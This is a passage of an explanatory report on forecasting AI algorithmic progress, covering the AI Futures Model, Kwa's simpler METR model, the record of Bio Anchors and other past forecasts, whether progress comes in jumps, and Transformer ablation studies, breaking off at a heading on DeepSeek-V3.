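### Research taste and runaway growth

In December 2025 the same group replaced its *AI 2027* models with the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which covers both timelines and takeoff. Three relations connect research to capability:

research effort = research taste × experiment throughput

dS/dt = research effort × S^(1−β)

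E = C × S

S is algorithmic efficiency, C is training compute and E is effective compute. The middle line is the research equation with research effort in place of R^λ.

Experiment throughput measures how much experimental work a laboratory gets done. It depends on coding labour and experiment compute, and neither can fully make up for a shortage of the other. Both have diminishing returns. Doubling the number of coders working in parallel is equivalent to making coding about 1.4 times as fast, and doubling experiment compute counts as only about a 1.6-fold increase.

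Research taste is skill at choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. On the model's scale, a median researcher at a leading laboratory has a taste of 1, and the best researcher in a thousand has a taste of 3.7. A laboratory whose researchers all had a taste of 3.7 would learn 3.7 times as much from the same experiments.

Effective compute feeds back into both factors. As E rises, AI can do a larger share of coding tasks, which raises throughput. Its taste also improves, and it replaces the human researchers it surpasses. More research effort raises S, which raises E again. The model uses 80% time horizons to work out how far along this loop AI is today. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by the time a skilled human needs, that an AI system completes at a set success rate. The evaluation organisation METR measures time horizons on software tasks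 and reports them for success rates of 50% and 80%.

Once AI does all the coding, still more coding labour adds little, because the laboratory runs short of compute for experiments. The question is then whether better taste alone can keep progress accelerating. Suppose compute and throughput stay fixed, and each doubling of effective compute brings m doublings of research taste. Taste is then proportional to S^m, and the growth rate of efficiency is

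g_S ∝ S^m · S^(−β) = S^(m−β)

If m is greater than β, the growth rate rises as S rises, so progress gets faster until it approaches some limit. The AI Futures Project calls this a taste-only singularity. Growth slows if m is less than β, because research then gets harder faster than taste improves. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* has a similar condition, r > 1, for a model without a separate term for taste.

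The size of the difference between β and m matters as well as its sign. Each doubling of research speed takes 2^(β/m − 1) times as long as the one before. In the median case β is 0.315 and m is 0.248, so each doubling takes 20% longer than the last. If the first took six months, the fifth would take just over a year.

In 38% of the simulations with Lifland's parameter values, m is greater than β and the doublings get shorter. In 17%, they shorten at least as quickly as in *AI 2027*, where each doubling took about 0.7 times as long as the last. Some of the other 62% avoid stalling because the full model also includes growing compute. In the median run, AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence in about five years.

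The 38% depends heavily on m, which nobody has measured directly. Lifland and his colleagues derived m from a small survey about how much better the best researchers are than median ones, and from how quickly AI has moved through the human range on other tasks. It is unclear whether research taste will improve at a similar pace, so the 38% is better read as the group's judgement than as an estimate from data.

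The new model moved the median-parameter date for a superhuman coder from January 2027 to December 2031. About two of the five years came from a lower estimate of how much AI would help before then, partly because the earlier timelines model had represented diminishing returns incorrectly. In that model, permanently doubling research speed also permanently doubled the growth rate, which is true only if β is 0. Another year came from treating experiment compute as an input to research.

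### A version with eight parameters

The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters. Thomas Kwa of METR objected that one of them, which controls whether successive doublings of the time horizon get easier, could by itself move the date of fully automated coding from 2028 to 2049. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) is his alternative. It has eight parameters and uses neither time horizons nor a separate measure of taste:

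dS/dt = (L / (1−f))^α · C^ζ · S^(1−β)

L is human labour, C is compute, and f is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. People work only on the tasks AI can't do, so automating 90% of all tasks puts ten times as much human labour on each remaining task. The share f rises along an S-shaped curve with the logarithm of effective compute and never quite reaches 100%. Kwa assumed that efficiency was growing 5x a year in January 2026, that AI could already do 25% to 50% of research tasks, and that β lies between 0.3 and 1.

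The median simulation reaches 99% automation in 2032. By 2035, most runs have research output 300 to 3,000 times higher than at the start and efficiency 1,000 to 100,000,000 times higher, although the summary at the top of Kwa's note gives the upper figure for efficiency as 10,000,000.

Kwa's forecast depends at least as much on continued spending on chips as on AI doing research. In the middle of his ranges, α is about 0.21, so doing 99% of the tasks with AI multiplies research output by only 100^0.21, or about 2.6. He also assumes that compute grows roughly 1,000-fold between 2026 and 2035, which multiplies research output by more than 100.

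The date of 99% automation depends most on β and on how much extra effective compute it takes to automate more tasks. Setting β to 0.9 moves the median date to 2034. Slower automation alone would push the date past 2036 only if going from 50% to 73% of tasks automated required efficiency to rise more than 37-fold. The relative importance of labour and compute makes little difference, because both are growing quickly.

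Kwa concluded that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it. His result shows that the AI Futures forecast doesn't depend on its most elaborate parts. But he took many of his parameter values from other timeline models and from asking around, so his result doesn't independently confirm the forecast. He also spent only about 15 hours on the project.

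### The assumptions side by side

In the table, M marks a value measured from data, J marks a judgement, and M+J marks a measurement that the modellers adjusted or combined with a guess. Rates are multiples per year.

| Model | Starting rate | Fixed, or responds to research? | β or r | How AI labour enters | Cap on efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bio Anchors (2020) | 1.3x (J) | Fixed | None | Not included | Yes (J) |
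| Epoch AI, Direct Approach (2023) | About 1.8x (M+J) | Fixed | None | Not included | Median about 160,000x (J) |
| Davidson (2023) | 1.3x (J) | Responds | r = 1.25 (M+J) | Does a growing share of research tasks | Yes, based on the human brain (J) |
| *GATE* (2025) | 2x (M) | Responds to spending | r = 1.25 for labour (M), 0.44 for money (M+J) | Only by making the economy richer | 10,000x or 100,000x (J) |
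| Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) | None; years of human work per milestone (J) | Responds to AI speed-up | r about 2.3 to 4, for the value of research labour (J) | Multiplies research speed by 5 to 2,000 | None; ends at superintelligence |
| AI Futures Project (December 2025) | Growth in 2024 (M+J) | Responds | β about 0.3 (M+J) | Writes code, then supplies research taste | Limit on research taste (J) |
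| METR, Kwa (February 2026) | 5x (J) | Responds | β from 0.3 to 1 (J) | Frees people for the remaining tasks | None, but automation stays below 100% |

Few of the values in these models are purely measured, and those that are come mostly from computer vision, chess and other fields outside language modelling. The later models represent the research process in more detail, but that detail has added more judgements than data. Their main advantage over a fixed rate is that readers can change an assumption they disagree with and see how the forecast changes.

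Comparing the values of β and r in the table also requires care. In the AI Futures Model, β describes the return to research effort, which already includes diminishing returns to labour and compute. Doubling both coders and experiment compute raises throughput by a factor of about 1.4 to 1.6, so a β of 0.315 corresponds to an r of roughly 1.6 to 2.1 in terms of those inputs, rather than the 3.2 obtained by simply inverting β.

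### The same start with two values of β

If efficiency is growing 5x a year today, as in Kwa's model, and research output doubles every year from now on, the two ends of his range for β lead to very different futures.

With a β of 0.3, efficiency is 5.8 times higher after one year, about 370 times higher after three and 33,000 times higher after five, by which time the pace has risen from 5x a year to almost 10x. With a β of 1, the gains are 3.3x, 17x and 73x, and the pace falls to about 2x a year. Research output is the same in both cases, but it grows fast enough to outpace the rising difficulty only when β is 0.3.

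A capability that needs a 10,000-fold gain in efficiency would arrive after four and a half years in the first case and twelve in the second. Kwa's dates vary less because compute also grows and contributes to capability. The gap is still larger than most disagreements over the starting rate would produce, but one year of data would barely reveal it. An observer would have to distinguish 5.8x growth from 3.3x, when estimates of the current rate range from about 3x to 60x.

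## How accurate have past forecasts been?

Forecasters who chose a rate of algorithmic progress in 2020 or 2022 can now compare it with several years of measurements. Only a few forecasters stated a rate, and most of them relied on the same study of image classifiers.

### A rate taken from image classification

In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), Hernandez and Brown of OpenAI retrained newer open-source networks until each matched the accuracy of AlexNet, the 2012 network that set off the current wave of interest in neural networks. They measured accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of labelling photographs. EfficientNet, from 2019, needed 44 times fewer operations than AlexNet, so the compute requirement had halved every 16 months, an efficiency gain of 1.7x a year. The trend is based on six networks and is sensitive to small choices. If AlexNet's developers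 had stopped training about two thirds of the way through, when it had reached almost all of its final accuracy, the measured gain would have been 30x.

Progress was faster in machine translation, where the compute needed fell 61-fold in three years, halving about every six months. Hernandez and Brown thought the 44x figure might strongly understate progress even for images, because it leaves out the advances that made AlexNet possible. They declined to predict whether the trend would continue.

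Ajeya Cotra used their paper as her main source on algorithmic progress for Bio Anchors, but assumed a slower rate, with halving times of 2 to 3.5 years depending on the biological comparison. Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, quotes her explanation that image classification is a narrow problem with a clear score that many researchers can work on directly, while nobody can yet optimise directly for transformative AI. She also wrote that she had spent less time on this part of the model than on any other.

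In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on existential risk with 169 participants, including 80 superforecasters, who had outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. One question asked how much ImageNet training efficiency would have improved by 2024 and by 2030. Hadshar converts the superforecasters' median answers into a halving time of 1.6 years in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, and describes their reasoning in a companion piece, *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*. One team calculated that the 44x trend would reach 382x by 2024 and 9,768x by 2030. Others replied that such rates seldom last, and that nobody had submitted new results to the leaderboard OpenAI had set up for them.

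The tournament closed in October 2022. That December, Erdil and Besiroglu's *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* estimated a halving time of nine months for image classification. In 2024, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated 8.4 months for language models.

| Source | Type | Subject | Halving time | Rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown (2020) | Measurement | Image classification | 16 months | 1.7x |
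| Cotra (2020) | Forecast | Transformative AI | 24–42 months | 1.2x–1.4x |
| Superforecasters (2022) | Forecast | Image classification | 19 months | 1.5x |
| Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) | Measurement | Image classification | 9 months | 2.5x |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Measurement | Language models | 8.4 months | 2.7x |

Both forecasts were slower than all three measured rates. Erdil and Besiroglu's 95% interval of 4 to 25 months includes the older 16-month figure and the superforecasters' 19 months, but not the 30 months that Cotra used as a typical value. Their data cover much the same years as the 2020 study, so Cotra's rate was probably already too slow for the decade before she wrote.

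### How much of the Bio Anchors error came from algorithms?

In 2025 John Crox updated Tom Davidson's takeoff model, which builds on Bio Anchors and uses the same cautious starting rate, with newer data. According to Crox's *Takeoff speeds update crunch time*, effective compute had been growing about 12x a year, compared with 2.5x in the original model. Astral Codex Ten draws on Crox's work but gives different totals, 10.7x a year observed and 3.6x expected. It concludes that the forecasts were close on spending and chip prices but far too low on algorithmic progress, at 1.3x a year when the actual rate was 3x.

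Underestimating algorithmic progress accounts for a shortfall of about 2.3x a year (3/1.3). On a logarithmic scale, this is about three quarters of the total error if the essay's totals are right and about half if Crox's are. It is the largest single error either way, but the essay overstates how much correcting it would change the dates. The essay says the new growth rates moved the model's forecast to 2030. By Crox's own account, the new rates for compute and algorithms together moved the forecast for full automation of the economy only from 2040 to late 2034.

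The rest came from a second change. Crox judged that the AI systems of 2024 could already do about 2.5% of AI research tasks, which cut the effective compute needed for full automation from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP and would alone have moved the date to 2032. The two changes together gave late 2028, and the mean of his final forecast, which allows for slower growth in spending, was 2030. *Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors*, a reply to the essay, argues that the compute requirement was the hard part of the problem and that Cotra got it seriously wrong. Crox's numbers partly support this, but his 2.5% is a judgement, and nobody will know the true requirement until an AI system meets it.

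Astral Codex Ten argues that Cotra's rate was low because it was based on matching AlexNet, which was easy by 2019, and efficiency improves faster on hard tasks where researchers still have plenty to discover. The 2020 data only partly support this. When Hernandez and Brown repeated their calculation for a much higher ImageNet accuracy, they found a halving time of 17 months, almost the same as before. Rates differed far more between fields. If Cotra had used their translation result, the closest they had to modern language models, she would have started from about 4x a year.

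Marius Hobbhahn, who now runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, argued in 2022 that algorithmic progress would be faster than Bio Anchors assumed. He also argued that the model was overconfident because Cotra had entered the rate of progress as a single number instead of a range. The model gave less than a 10% chance to timelines as short as today's median forecast.

### The chance of a threefold acceleration

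In August 2025 METR published a pilot study, carried out with the Forecasting Research Institute, on whether AI research by AI systems will speed up progress. The participants were 10 superforecasters and 8 people with experience in AI research or AI forecasting (the "experts"). They estimated the probability that effective compute would grow by at least as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. The median estimate was 20% among experts and 8% among superforecasters. Both groups thought a jump in post-training was more likely than a jump in physical compute.

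Under METR's definition of effective compute, a team using the older algorithms has about three months to adapt them to the larger scale. A hypothetical panel of experts would decide whether two models perform equally well by judging the models' economic value.

The threshold is very demanding. If effective compute grew 10x a year between 2018 and 2024, it grew a million-fold in six years. Meeting the threshold would require the same growth in two years, or 1,000x a year. If training compute keeps growing 5x a year, the rate in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, algorithmic progress would have to contribute a further 200x a year. Even with algorithmic progress at MIRI's catch-up rate of 60x a year, effective compute would grow only 300x a year.

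Events up to December 2026 cannot settle the question, because two-year periods that begin as late as January 2027 still count, but they do show some acceleration. Time horizons on METR's software tasks doubled about every seven months over the longer run and about every three and a half months in 2025. METR's 2026 finding of acceleration at Anthropic, to which the AI Futures Model had given a low probability, also makes a yes more likely than it looked in 2025. But time horizons don't measure effective compute, and their growth only became roughly twice as fast, which is well short of a tripling.

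Participants also gave forecasts conditional on AI outperforming human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects. Under that condition, the superforecasters' median rose to 18%, while the experts' barely changed, to 20.5%. There were so few participants that one or two people changing their forecasts could shift either median, and on several questions their answers differed by orders of magnitude.

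### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, has publicly revised his forecasts in both directions. At the start of 2025, he gave a 25% chance that AI could fully automate AI research by the start of 2029. He thought there was a reasonable case that much larger reinforcement learning runs would drive very fast progress that year, with 50% time horizons reaching eight hours by about August, but this didn't happen. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he estimated that time horizons were doubling every 135 days that year, faster than the 185 days of 2024 but slower than the pace he had thought plausible. He lowered his 25% estimate to 15% and forecast a doubling time of about 170 days over the next two years.

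This time, a series of models from Anthropic and OpenAI, starting with Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, beat his expectations. He had forecast that time horizons would double every 170 days, or grow 4.4x a year, but he later reported that they doubled every three and a half months in 2025, a rate of about 11x a year. He had also expected progress in 2026, measured by effective compute or the ECI, to be a bit slower than in 2025. By March 2026 he expected it to be considerably faster, and had raised his probability of full automation by the end of 2028 to about 26%.

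In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), Greenblatt identifies one clear mistake. He had expected time horizons to be about 4 times longer on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas than on METR's tasks, but he now thinks they are around 20 times longer, and possibly more than 100. On such tasks an AI system can write its own tests and keep correcting its work until they pass, so an occasional bad decision does little harm. He predicted 50% time horizons of years to decades on these tasks by the end of 2026. Testing this prediction would require projects that take skilled people years, with a reliable estimate of how long each one takes.

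RAND's projections are much less specific. Price, Alkire and Ahmadi's April 2025 report, *Algorithmic Advancement in Artificial Intelligence*, identifies two possible sources of near-term improvement: producing or selecting better training data, and finding algorithms that learn more from each piece of data or cost less to run than Transformers. If neither succeeds, the report expects small specialised models to dominate the market. If only the data improve, work on large models would continue, but small ones would probably still dominate. If both succeed, ever-larger models would remain important.

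Events so far fit the third scenario best. Patel and Han found large savings from newer datasets, and the compute used for the biggest training runs has kept growing. But "dominate" could refer to number of users, revenue or capability. If small models answered most everyday questions while large ones did the hardest work, the second scenario would look correct too.

### What makes scoring hard

The measure of progress has changed repeatedly. In 2020 it was accuracy in classifying photographs, by 2024 it was error in predicting text, and now it is usually a composite of benchmarks. Epoch AI moved its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to a new statistical model in November 2026 (Epoch AI, *Our latest work*), so forecasts in ECI points need to specify the version.

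Many forecasts are also too vague for two people to score them the same way. Crox projected that by the end of 2025 AI would automate very roughly 10% of AI research tasks, and that revenue at the leading AI companies would grow 3x to 10x over the year. There is no agreed list of research tasks to check the first projection against. The second was right, since the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI grew about 4.8x, from $6.4 billion to $30.4 billion, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*.

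A more basic difficulty is that compute and algorithms have improved together. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates that for training runs of 10¹⁶ FLOP, tiny by current standards, a decade of algorithmic progress may have reduced the compute needed by only 20x, compared with the 22,000x that Ho and colleagues inferred. That is 1.35x a year, very close to the Bio Anchors rate. Cotra was forecasting enormous training runs, so the larger figure is the fairer comparison, but the size of her error depends on the scale of the training runs used to measure it.

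Past forecasts are hard to judge because the rate of recent progress is still uncertain. When Ho and colleagues compared individual pairs of models in 2025, they found compute savings of 2x to 400x a year, with a median of about 10x, and called the method quite unreliable. A 2023 forecast of 3x a year could therefore be almost exactly right or far too low.

### Do the errors run in one direction?

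Forecasts of benchmark scores are easier to check, and most of the older ones were too low. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) scored the 2022 tournament's forecasts of three language model benchmarks and of when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. On average, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes a probability of 9.7%, and domain experts had given them 24.6%. The same participants were too optimistic about green hydrogen and about capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so they were not cautious about all technology.

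A newer panel made a similar mistake. In late 2025, its median expert predicted that the best score on a set of hard programming problems would reach 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached that score soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. A commenter pointed out that the test had only 15 problems, so 33% meant solving five.

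The 421 people who answered a survey about 2025 did better. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results on five benchmarks. The forecasts were almost exactly right on two, too low on two and too high on one. The one they overestimated was a set of software repairs, on which the median forecast was 88% and the best model scored 80.9%. Half of the respondents expected AI to outperform people at every task by 2030, so they were more optimistic than the tournament's participants, but they still underestimated revenue by almost half.

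Benchmark scores reflect larger training runs as well as better methods, so none of this directly tests forecasts of algorithmic efficiency. The dated efficiency forecasts old enough to check are those of Cotra, Davidson and the 2022 tournament. All three were too low, but Davidson took his rate from Cotra, and both Cotra and the tournament relied on the 2020 ImageNet study. The three forecasts therefore amount to little more than one independent error, which is too few to establish a general bias. Cotra and the median superforecaster also predicted slower progress than the ImageNet study had measured. Extending that study's trend of 1.7x a year would have been more accurate, though still too slow.

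## Does progress come steadily or in jumps?

Anyone who extends a past rate of algorithmic progress assumes that future gains will arrive much as past ones did. If progress comes from many small improvements, good and bad luck mostly cancel out and the trend should be smooth. If most progress comes from a few large advances, the average over a decade is a poor guide to the next five years. Six 1.2x improvements a year multiply to roughly 3x a year, which is the same average rate as one 243x advance every five years.

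### The argument before language models

In 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated on their shared blog whether one AI project could leap far ahead of the rest of the world. In *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness?* (2018), Hanson cites research on innovation in general, which finds that most of the value comes from many small innovations. He accepts that there are exceptions, such as nuclear weapons. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he says intelligence is more like living organisms and industrial economies, which progress through lots of little things, than like an academic theory with a simple core.

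*Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* quotes Yudkowsky's 2008 argument that an AI rewriting its own methods would either run out of improvements quickly or take off, because anything in between would need exactly the right rate of diminishing returns. But AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* points out that such a feedback loop is not strictly a discontinuity, since progress could become very fast through a long series of small steps.

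Yudkowsky later offered as evidence AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 Google DeepMind program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, without studying human games, and outplayed its predecessors. Hanson replied that one big earthquake shouldn't much change anyone's estimate of how earthquakes vary in size, though two big advances in a row would be stronger evidence. He proposed a test using citations, whose distribution is nearly the same in most research fields once each paper's count is divided by its field's average. If machine learning depended unusually heavily on big advances, its citations should be unusually concentrated in a few papers. Hanson acknowledged that the test could fail because citations may track how an advance ranks within its field, in which case fields with large and small advances would look alike.

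The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued for continuous progress in a 2018 essay. He argued that before anyone builds an extremely capable AI, someone will build a slightly worse one that has almost as large an effect. He predicted that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. He still put the chance of a faster takeoff at about one in three, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

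When Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) discussed the essay, Yudkowsky objected that a system with 95% of the necessary technology need not have even 10% of the impact. He argued that AlphaGo, an earlier Go program, added few new ideas to existing AI but still broke the trend in playing strength, and that chimpanzees have most of the biology behind human intelligence but none of the technology. Christiano answered that evolution had not been selecting chimpanzees for science or toolmaking, so a small change could produce a huge gain. AI companies, he said, do work directly on making their systems useful, and would take such a gain as soon as it was available.

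Much of this dispute concerns AI's effects, which can arrive suddenly even if efficiency rises smoothly. The Astral Codex Ten essay describes a hypothetical AI whose effective IQ triples every year. The rise from 5 to 15 leads only to a paper in a minor journal, while the rise from 66 to 200 transforms society. A sudden impact therefore doesn't show that the underlying methods improved in a jump.

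### A paradigm that needs far less compute

Steven Byrnes doubts that training methods for language models have improved quickly, but he expects a jump in efficiency. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he predicts that a different kind of learning algorithm will reach superintelligence and that language models never will. He thinks the new algorithm will reach human-level ability with 1,000 times less training compute than developers used for language models in 2022, perhaps on one gaming graphics card. He expects only 0 to 30 person-years of research between the point when this approach first looks impressive and superintelligence. By his reading, *AI 2027* puts the same stretch at millions of person-years.

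Byrnes's main evidence is the human brain. He describes the cortex as a fairly uniform learning algorithm that nobody yet understands, but that is simple enough for a small genome to specify. The same design lets people learn to run companies or control unfamiliar robots. He answers the objection that someone would already have found such an algorithm by arguing that good ideas sometimes go unnoticed for years, as wheels on suitcases did. He concedes that this is rare for very profitable technologies.

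The brain shows that another way of learning is possible. It is much weaker evidence for the 1,000-fold saving, which depends on Byrnes's views about what the brain computes, or for how soon anyone will find the algorithm. He guesses 5 to 25 years. He also expects language models to be only helpful tools in the search, like earlier research software. That looks less likely to hold now that AI has helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026. Byrnes had given the hypothesis, still unproved when he wrote in June 2025, as an example of a hard problem that might have an elegant solution.

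Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, also expects new ideas to matter more, though his claim is much weaker than Byrnes's. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) reports his view that an "age of scaling" from 2020 to 2025 would give way to another age of research.

### Which inventions produced the past gains?

The history of language models allows a more direct test. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT tried to identify which inventions produced the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues had inferred for 2012 to 2023.

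The researchers started with ablations, experiments that change or remove one component at a time to measure its contribution. They swapped older components into a small modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters and compared how much compute each version needed to reach the same prediction error.

| Newer component | What it changes | Compute saving |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation before each layer instead of after | How the model rescales signals | 1.87x |
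| AdamW instead of SGD | How training adjusts the parameters | 1.67x |
| Rotary position encoding | How the model represents word order | 1.44x |
| SwiGLU instead of GeLU | A function inside each layer | 1.17x |
| Newer learning-rate schedules | The size of adjustments over time | Less than 1.05x |

The savings also overlapped. Multiplying the separate estimates for four post-2017 changes predicted a saving of 3.55x, but undoing all four together showed a saving of only 1.33x. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might run worse than in the original Model T. The swap would then exaggerate how much engines have improved.

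The largest change studied was the move from LSTMs to Transformers. An LSTM, the standard design for language models before 2017, reads text one token at a time and keeps a running summary. A Transformer can compare all the tokens in a passage directly. At this small scale, the modern Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM. Estimates from other studies for better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the model for each token, brought the total to about 76x. That left a gap of about 290x to explain.

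Gundlach and colleagues then trained the designs at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters, and fitted the prediction error L to training compute C:

L − 1.9 = A / C^α

Here 1.9 is the estimated error that no model can remove, and a larger α means the rest of the error falls faster as compute grows. The estimated α was 0.093 for the modern Transformer, 0.089 for a 2017-style Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. Later refinements to the Transformer barely changed how well it scales, but both versions scaled much better than the LSTM.

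The Transformer is a scale-dependent improvement, meaning that its benefit grows with training compute. Based on the fitted exponents, its advantage over the LSTM grows about 2.4-fold each time the Transformer's compute rises tenfold. To see why this matters, suppose method A cuts the compute needed by 2x at every scale, while method B cuts it by 2x at 10¹⁸ FLOP and by a factor that doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. An experiment at 10¹⁸ FLOP would show no difference between them, but at 10²⁴ FLOP A would still save 2x and B would save 128x.

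Correcting the balance between model size and data also saves more at larger scales. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended spending most extra compute on larger models, so a tenfold increase in compute would make the model 5.4 times larger and the dataset only 1.9 times larger. DeepMind found in its 2022 Chinchilla paper that the two should grow about equally. Gundlach and colleagues derived a formula for the compute this saves, which gives about 1.2x at 10²⁰ FLOP, 3.7x at 1.3 × 10²² and 7x at 10²³.

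They extrapolated these results to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for 2023 training runs. Because efficiency gains multiply, the table gives each one's share of the logarithm of the total gain.

| Source of gain | Efficiency gain | Share of log gain |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early Transformer | 352x | 72% |
| Chinchilla-style balancing | 3.7x | 16% |
| Scale-independent changes, including mixture of experts | 2.6x | 12% |
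| Total | 3,360x | 100% |

The total works out at about 2.1x a year from 2012 to 2023, compared with 2.8x for the 22,000-fold estimate.

The 72% figure is much less certain than it looks. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho objects that the LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the result extrapolates across about five orders of magnitude. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the two exponents by 25%, the total ranged from 485x to 35,860x, though the two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of it. They also left data and tokenisers out of the total, and including both at the paper's own estimates would lower the Transformer's share to about 60%.

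Mixture of experts may also account for more of the gain than Gundlach and colleagues assumed. They used a fixed 2x saving, but Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites one study that found a 7x saving at 10²² FLOP and another that found 20x at 10²⁰, with both savings growing with scale. The finding that a few changes produced most of the measured gain is more reliable than the exact share assigned to each change.

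### How a smooth curve can hide jumps

Gundlach and colleagues estimate by extrapolation that the modern Transformer was already about 77 times as efficient as the LSTM at 2017 compute levels. If efficiency improves 3x a year, that gain equals about four years of progress from one invention, but the usual trend lines show no such jump.

Slow adoption can make a sudden improvement look like steady progress. If another fifth of laboratories adopts a 10x improvement each year, the field's average efficiency, measured on a logarithmic scale, rises a steady 1.6x a year for five years. Statistical methods smooth the curve further. Ho and colleagues' 2024 model has a constant growth rate, so it would have turned even an abrupt change into a steady trend.

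Growing compute similarly spreads the benefits of a scale-dependent improvement over time. Gundlach and colleagues considered a series of ever-larger Transformers with no further changes in method. Efficiency appears to grow about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but not at all when measured against ordinary Transformers. A forecaster who extends the 63% trend has to assume that compute will keep growing, but doesn't have to assume that anyone will discover anything new.

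Scale can affect the timing of discoveries too. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes suggests that researchers corrected the Kaplan rule soon after training runs became large enough for the mistake to matter. Large advances may therefore arrive more regularly than they would by chance alone, as long as training runs keep growing.

Some progress seems to come in small steps. Epoch AI notes that capabilities improved over the year before its 2026 essay without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than scale-dependent inventions do. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, the gains from newer datasets came mostly from better collection and filtering of web text. Byrnes quotes Dario Amodei as saying that leading companies often find improvements of about 1.2x, sometimes 2x and occasionally 10x. One 10x improvement equals about 13 successive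 1.2x improvements, so the rare large ones could matter as much as all the rest, but Amodei doesn't say how often they occur.

### Were reasoning models a jump?

In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. Forethought thinks this kind of training was probably the largest single jump in AI performance of the last few years. Early estimates suggested it was worth roughly 10x on some tests. If so, it was equivalent to about two years of progress at 3x a year, or one year at 10x a year.

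Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (2026), reports that Epoch AI estimates growth in its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) sped up in early 2024, and that METR's time horizons have also grown faster since 2024. The ECI change came several months before o1 was released. Either the date is imprecise, which is likely with such noisy data, or something else had already begun to speed up progress.

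Growth also stayed fast, with METR still putting the doubling time for time horizons at about 3.6 months in November 2026, almost unchanged from 2025. After a single jump, scores would have risen once and then returned to their old rate of growth. The sustained pace looks more like the result of a new method that developers kept scaling up and refining. However, larger training runs and longer reasoning also raise both measures.

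A later case shows how hard it is to identify a jump from one model. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, from early 2026, seemed to deliver six months of progress in two months on Anthropic's version of the ECI, but outside estimates using Epoch AI's version put it on trend. Todd thinks Anthropic's version probably contains more coding and agent tasks. He finds chance or an unusually large training run the most plausible explanation for the apparent jump. Mythos cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggests it was a much larger model.

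### What jumps do to a forecast

Suppose two forecasters agree that efficiency has grown 3x a year on average, and both want to predict the total gain over the next five years.

If progress comes in small steps, with about six independent improvements a year of 1.2x each, the total gain is about 3x a year. Over five years, the expected number of improvements is 30, with about an 80% chance of between 23 and 37. That range corresponds to a total gain of between 66x and 850x, with a central estimate of about 240x. In practice the range should be wider, because the 3x rate is uncertain.

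The other forecast includes occasional jumps as large as the Transformer. There has been one such jump, of 77x, in the 14 years since AlexNet, which suggests a chance of about 7% a year. If the average of 3x a year already includes these jumps, ordinary improvements account for only about 2.2x a year.

| Jumps in five years | Probability | Total gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 53x |
| One | 26% | 4,100x |
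| Two or more | 4% | At least 310,000x |

Both forecasts have the same average on a logarithmic scale, but the second has a much lower median and a 30% chance of a gain of at least 4,100x. The full 3x trend already includes past jumps, so a forecaster who adds a chance of jumps to it counts them twice.

The 7% is little more than a guess, since one event in 14 years is compatible with anything from about 0.4% to 34% a year. If the probability is spread evenly over Byrnes's range of 5 to 25 years, it would add about a 5% chance each year, starting in 2030, of a much larger break.

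The history of the Transformer suggests that even a large advance would take several years to have its full effect, while laboratories adopted it and trained larger models. Forecasts for the next year or two can therefore reasonably extend the recent trend. A five-year forecast should have a somewhat lower median than the trend implies and a much higher upper limit.

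## What did DeepSeek-V3 and R1 show about the pace?

In January 2025, many people thought they were seeing a jump of this kind. The Chinese company DeepSeek had released the language model DeepSeek-V3 on 26 December 2024 and put the cost of training it at only $5.6 million. On 20 January it released R1, a version of V3 trained to reason at length, which roughly matched OpenAI's o1. Nvidia's share price then fell by about 17%. RAND's commentary *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), published in early February, described the cost figure as a challenge to assumptions about the resources that frontier AI requires. DeepSeek published the parameters of both models and long accounts of how it trained them, so outsiders can check much of what it reported.

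### How V3 saved compute

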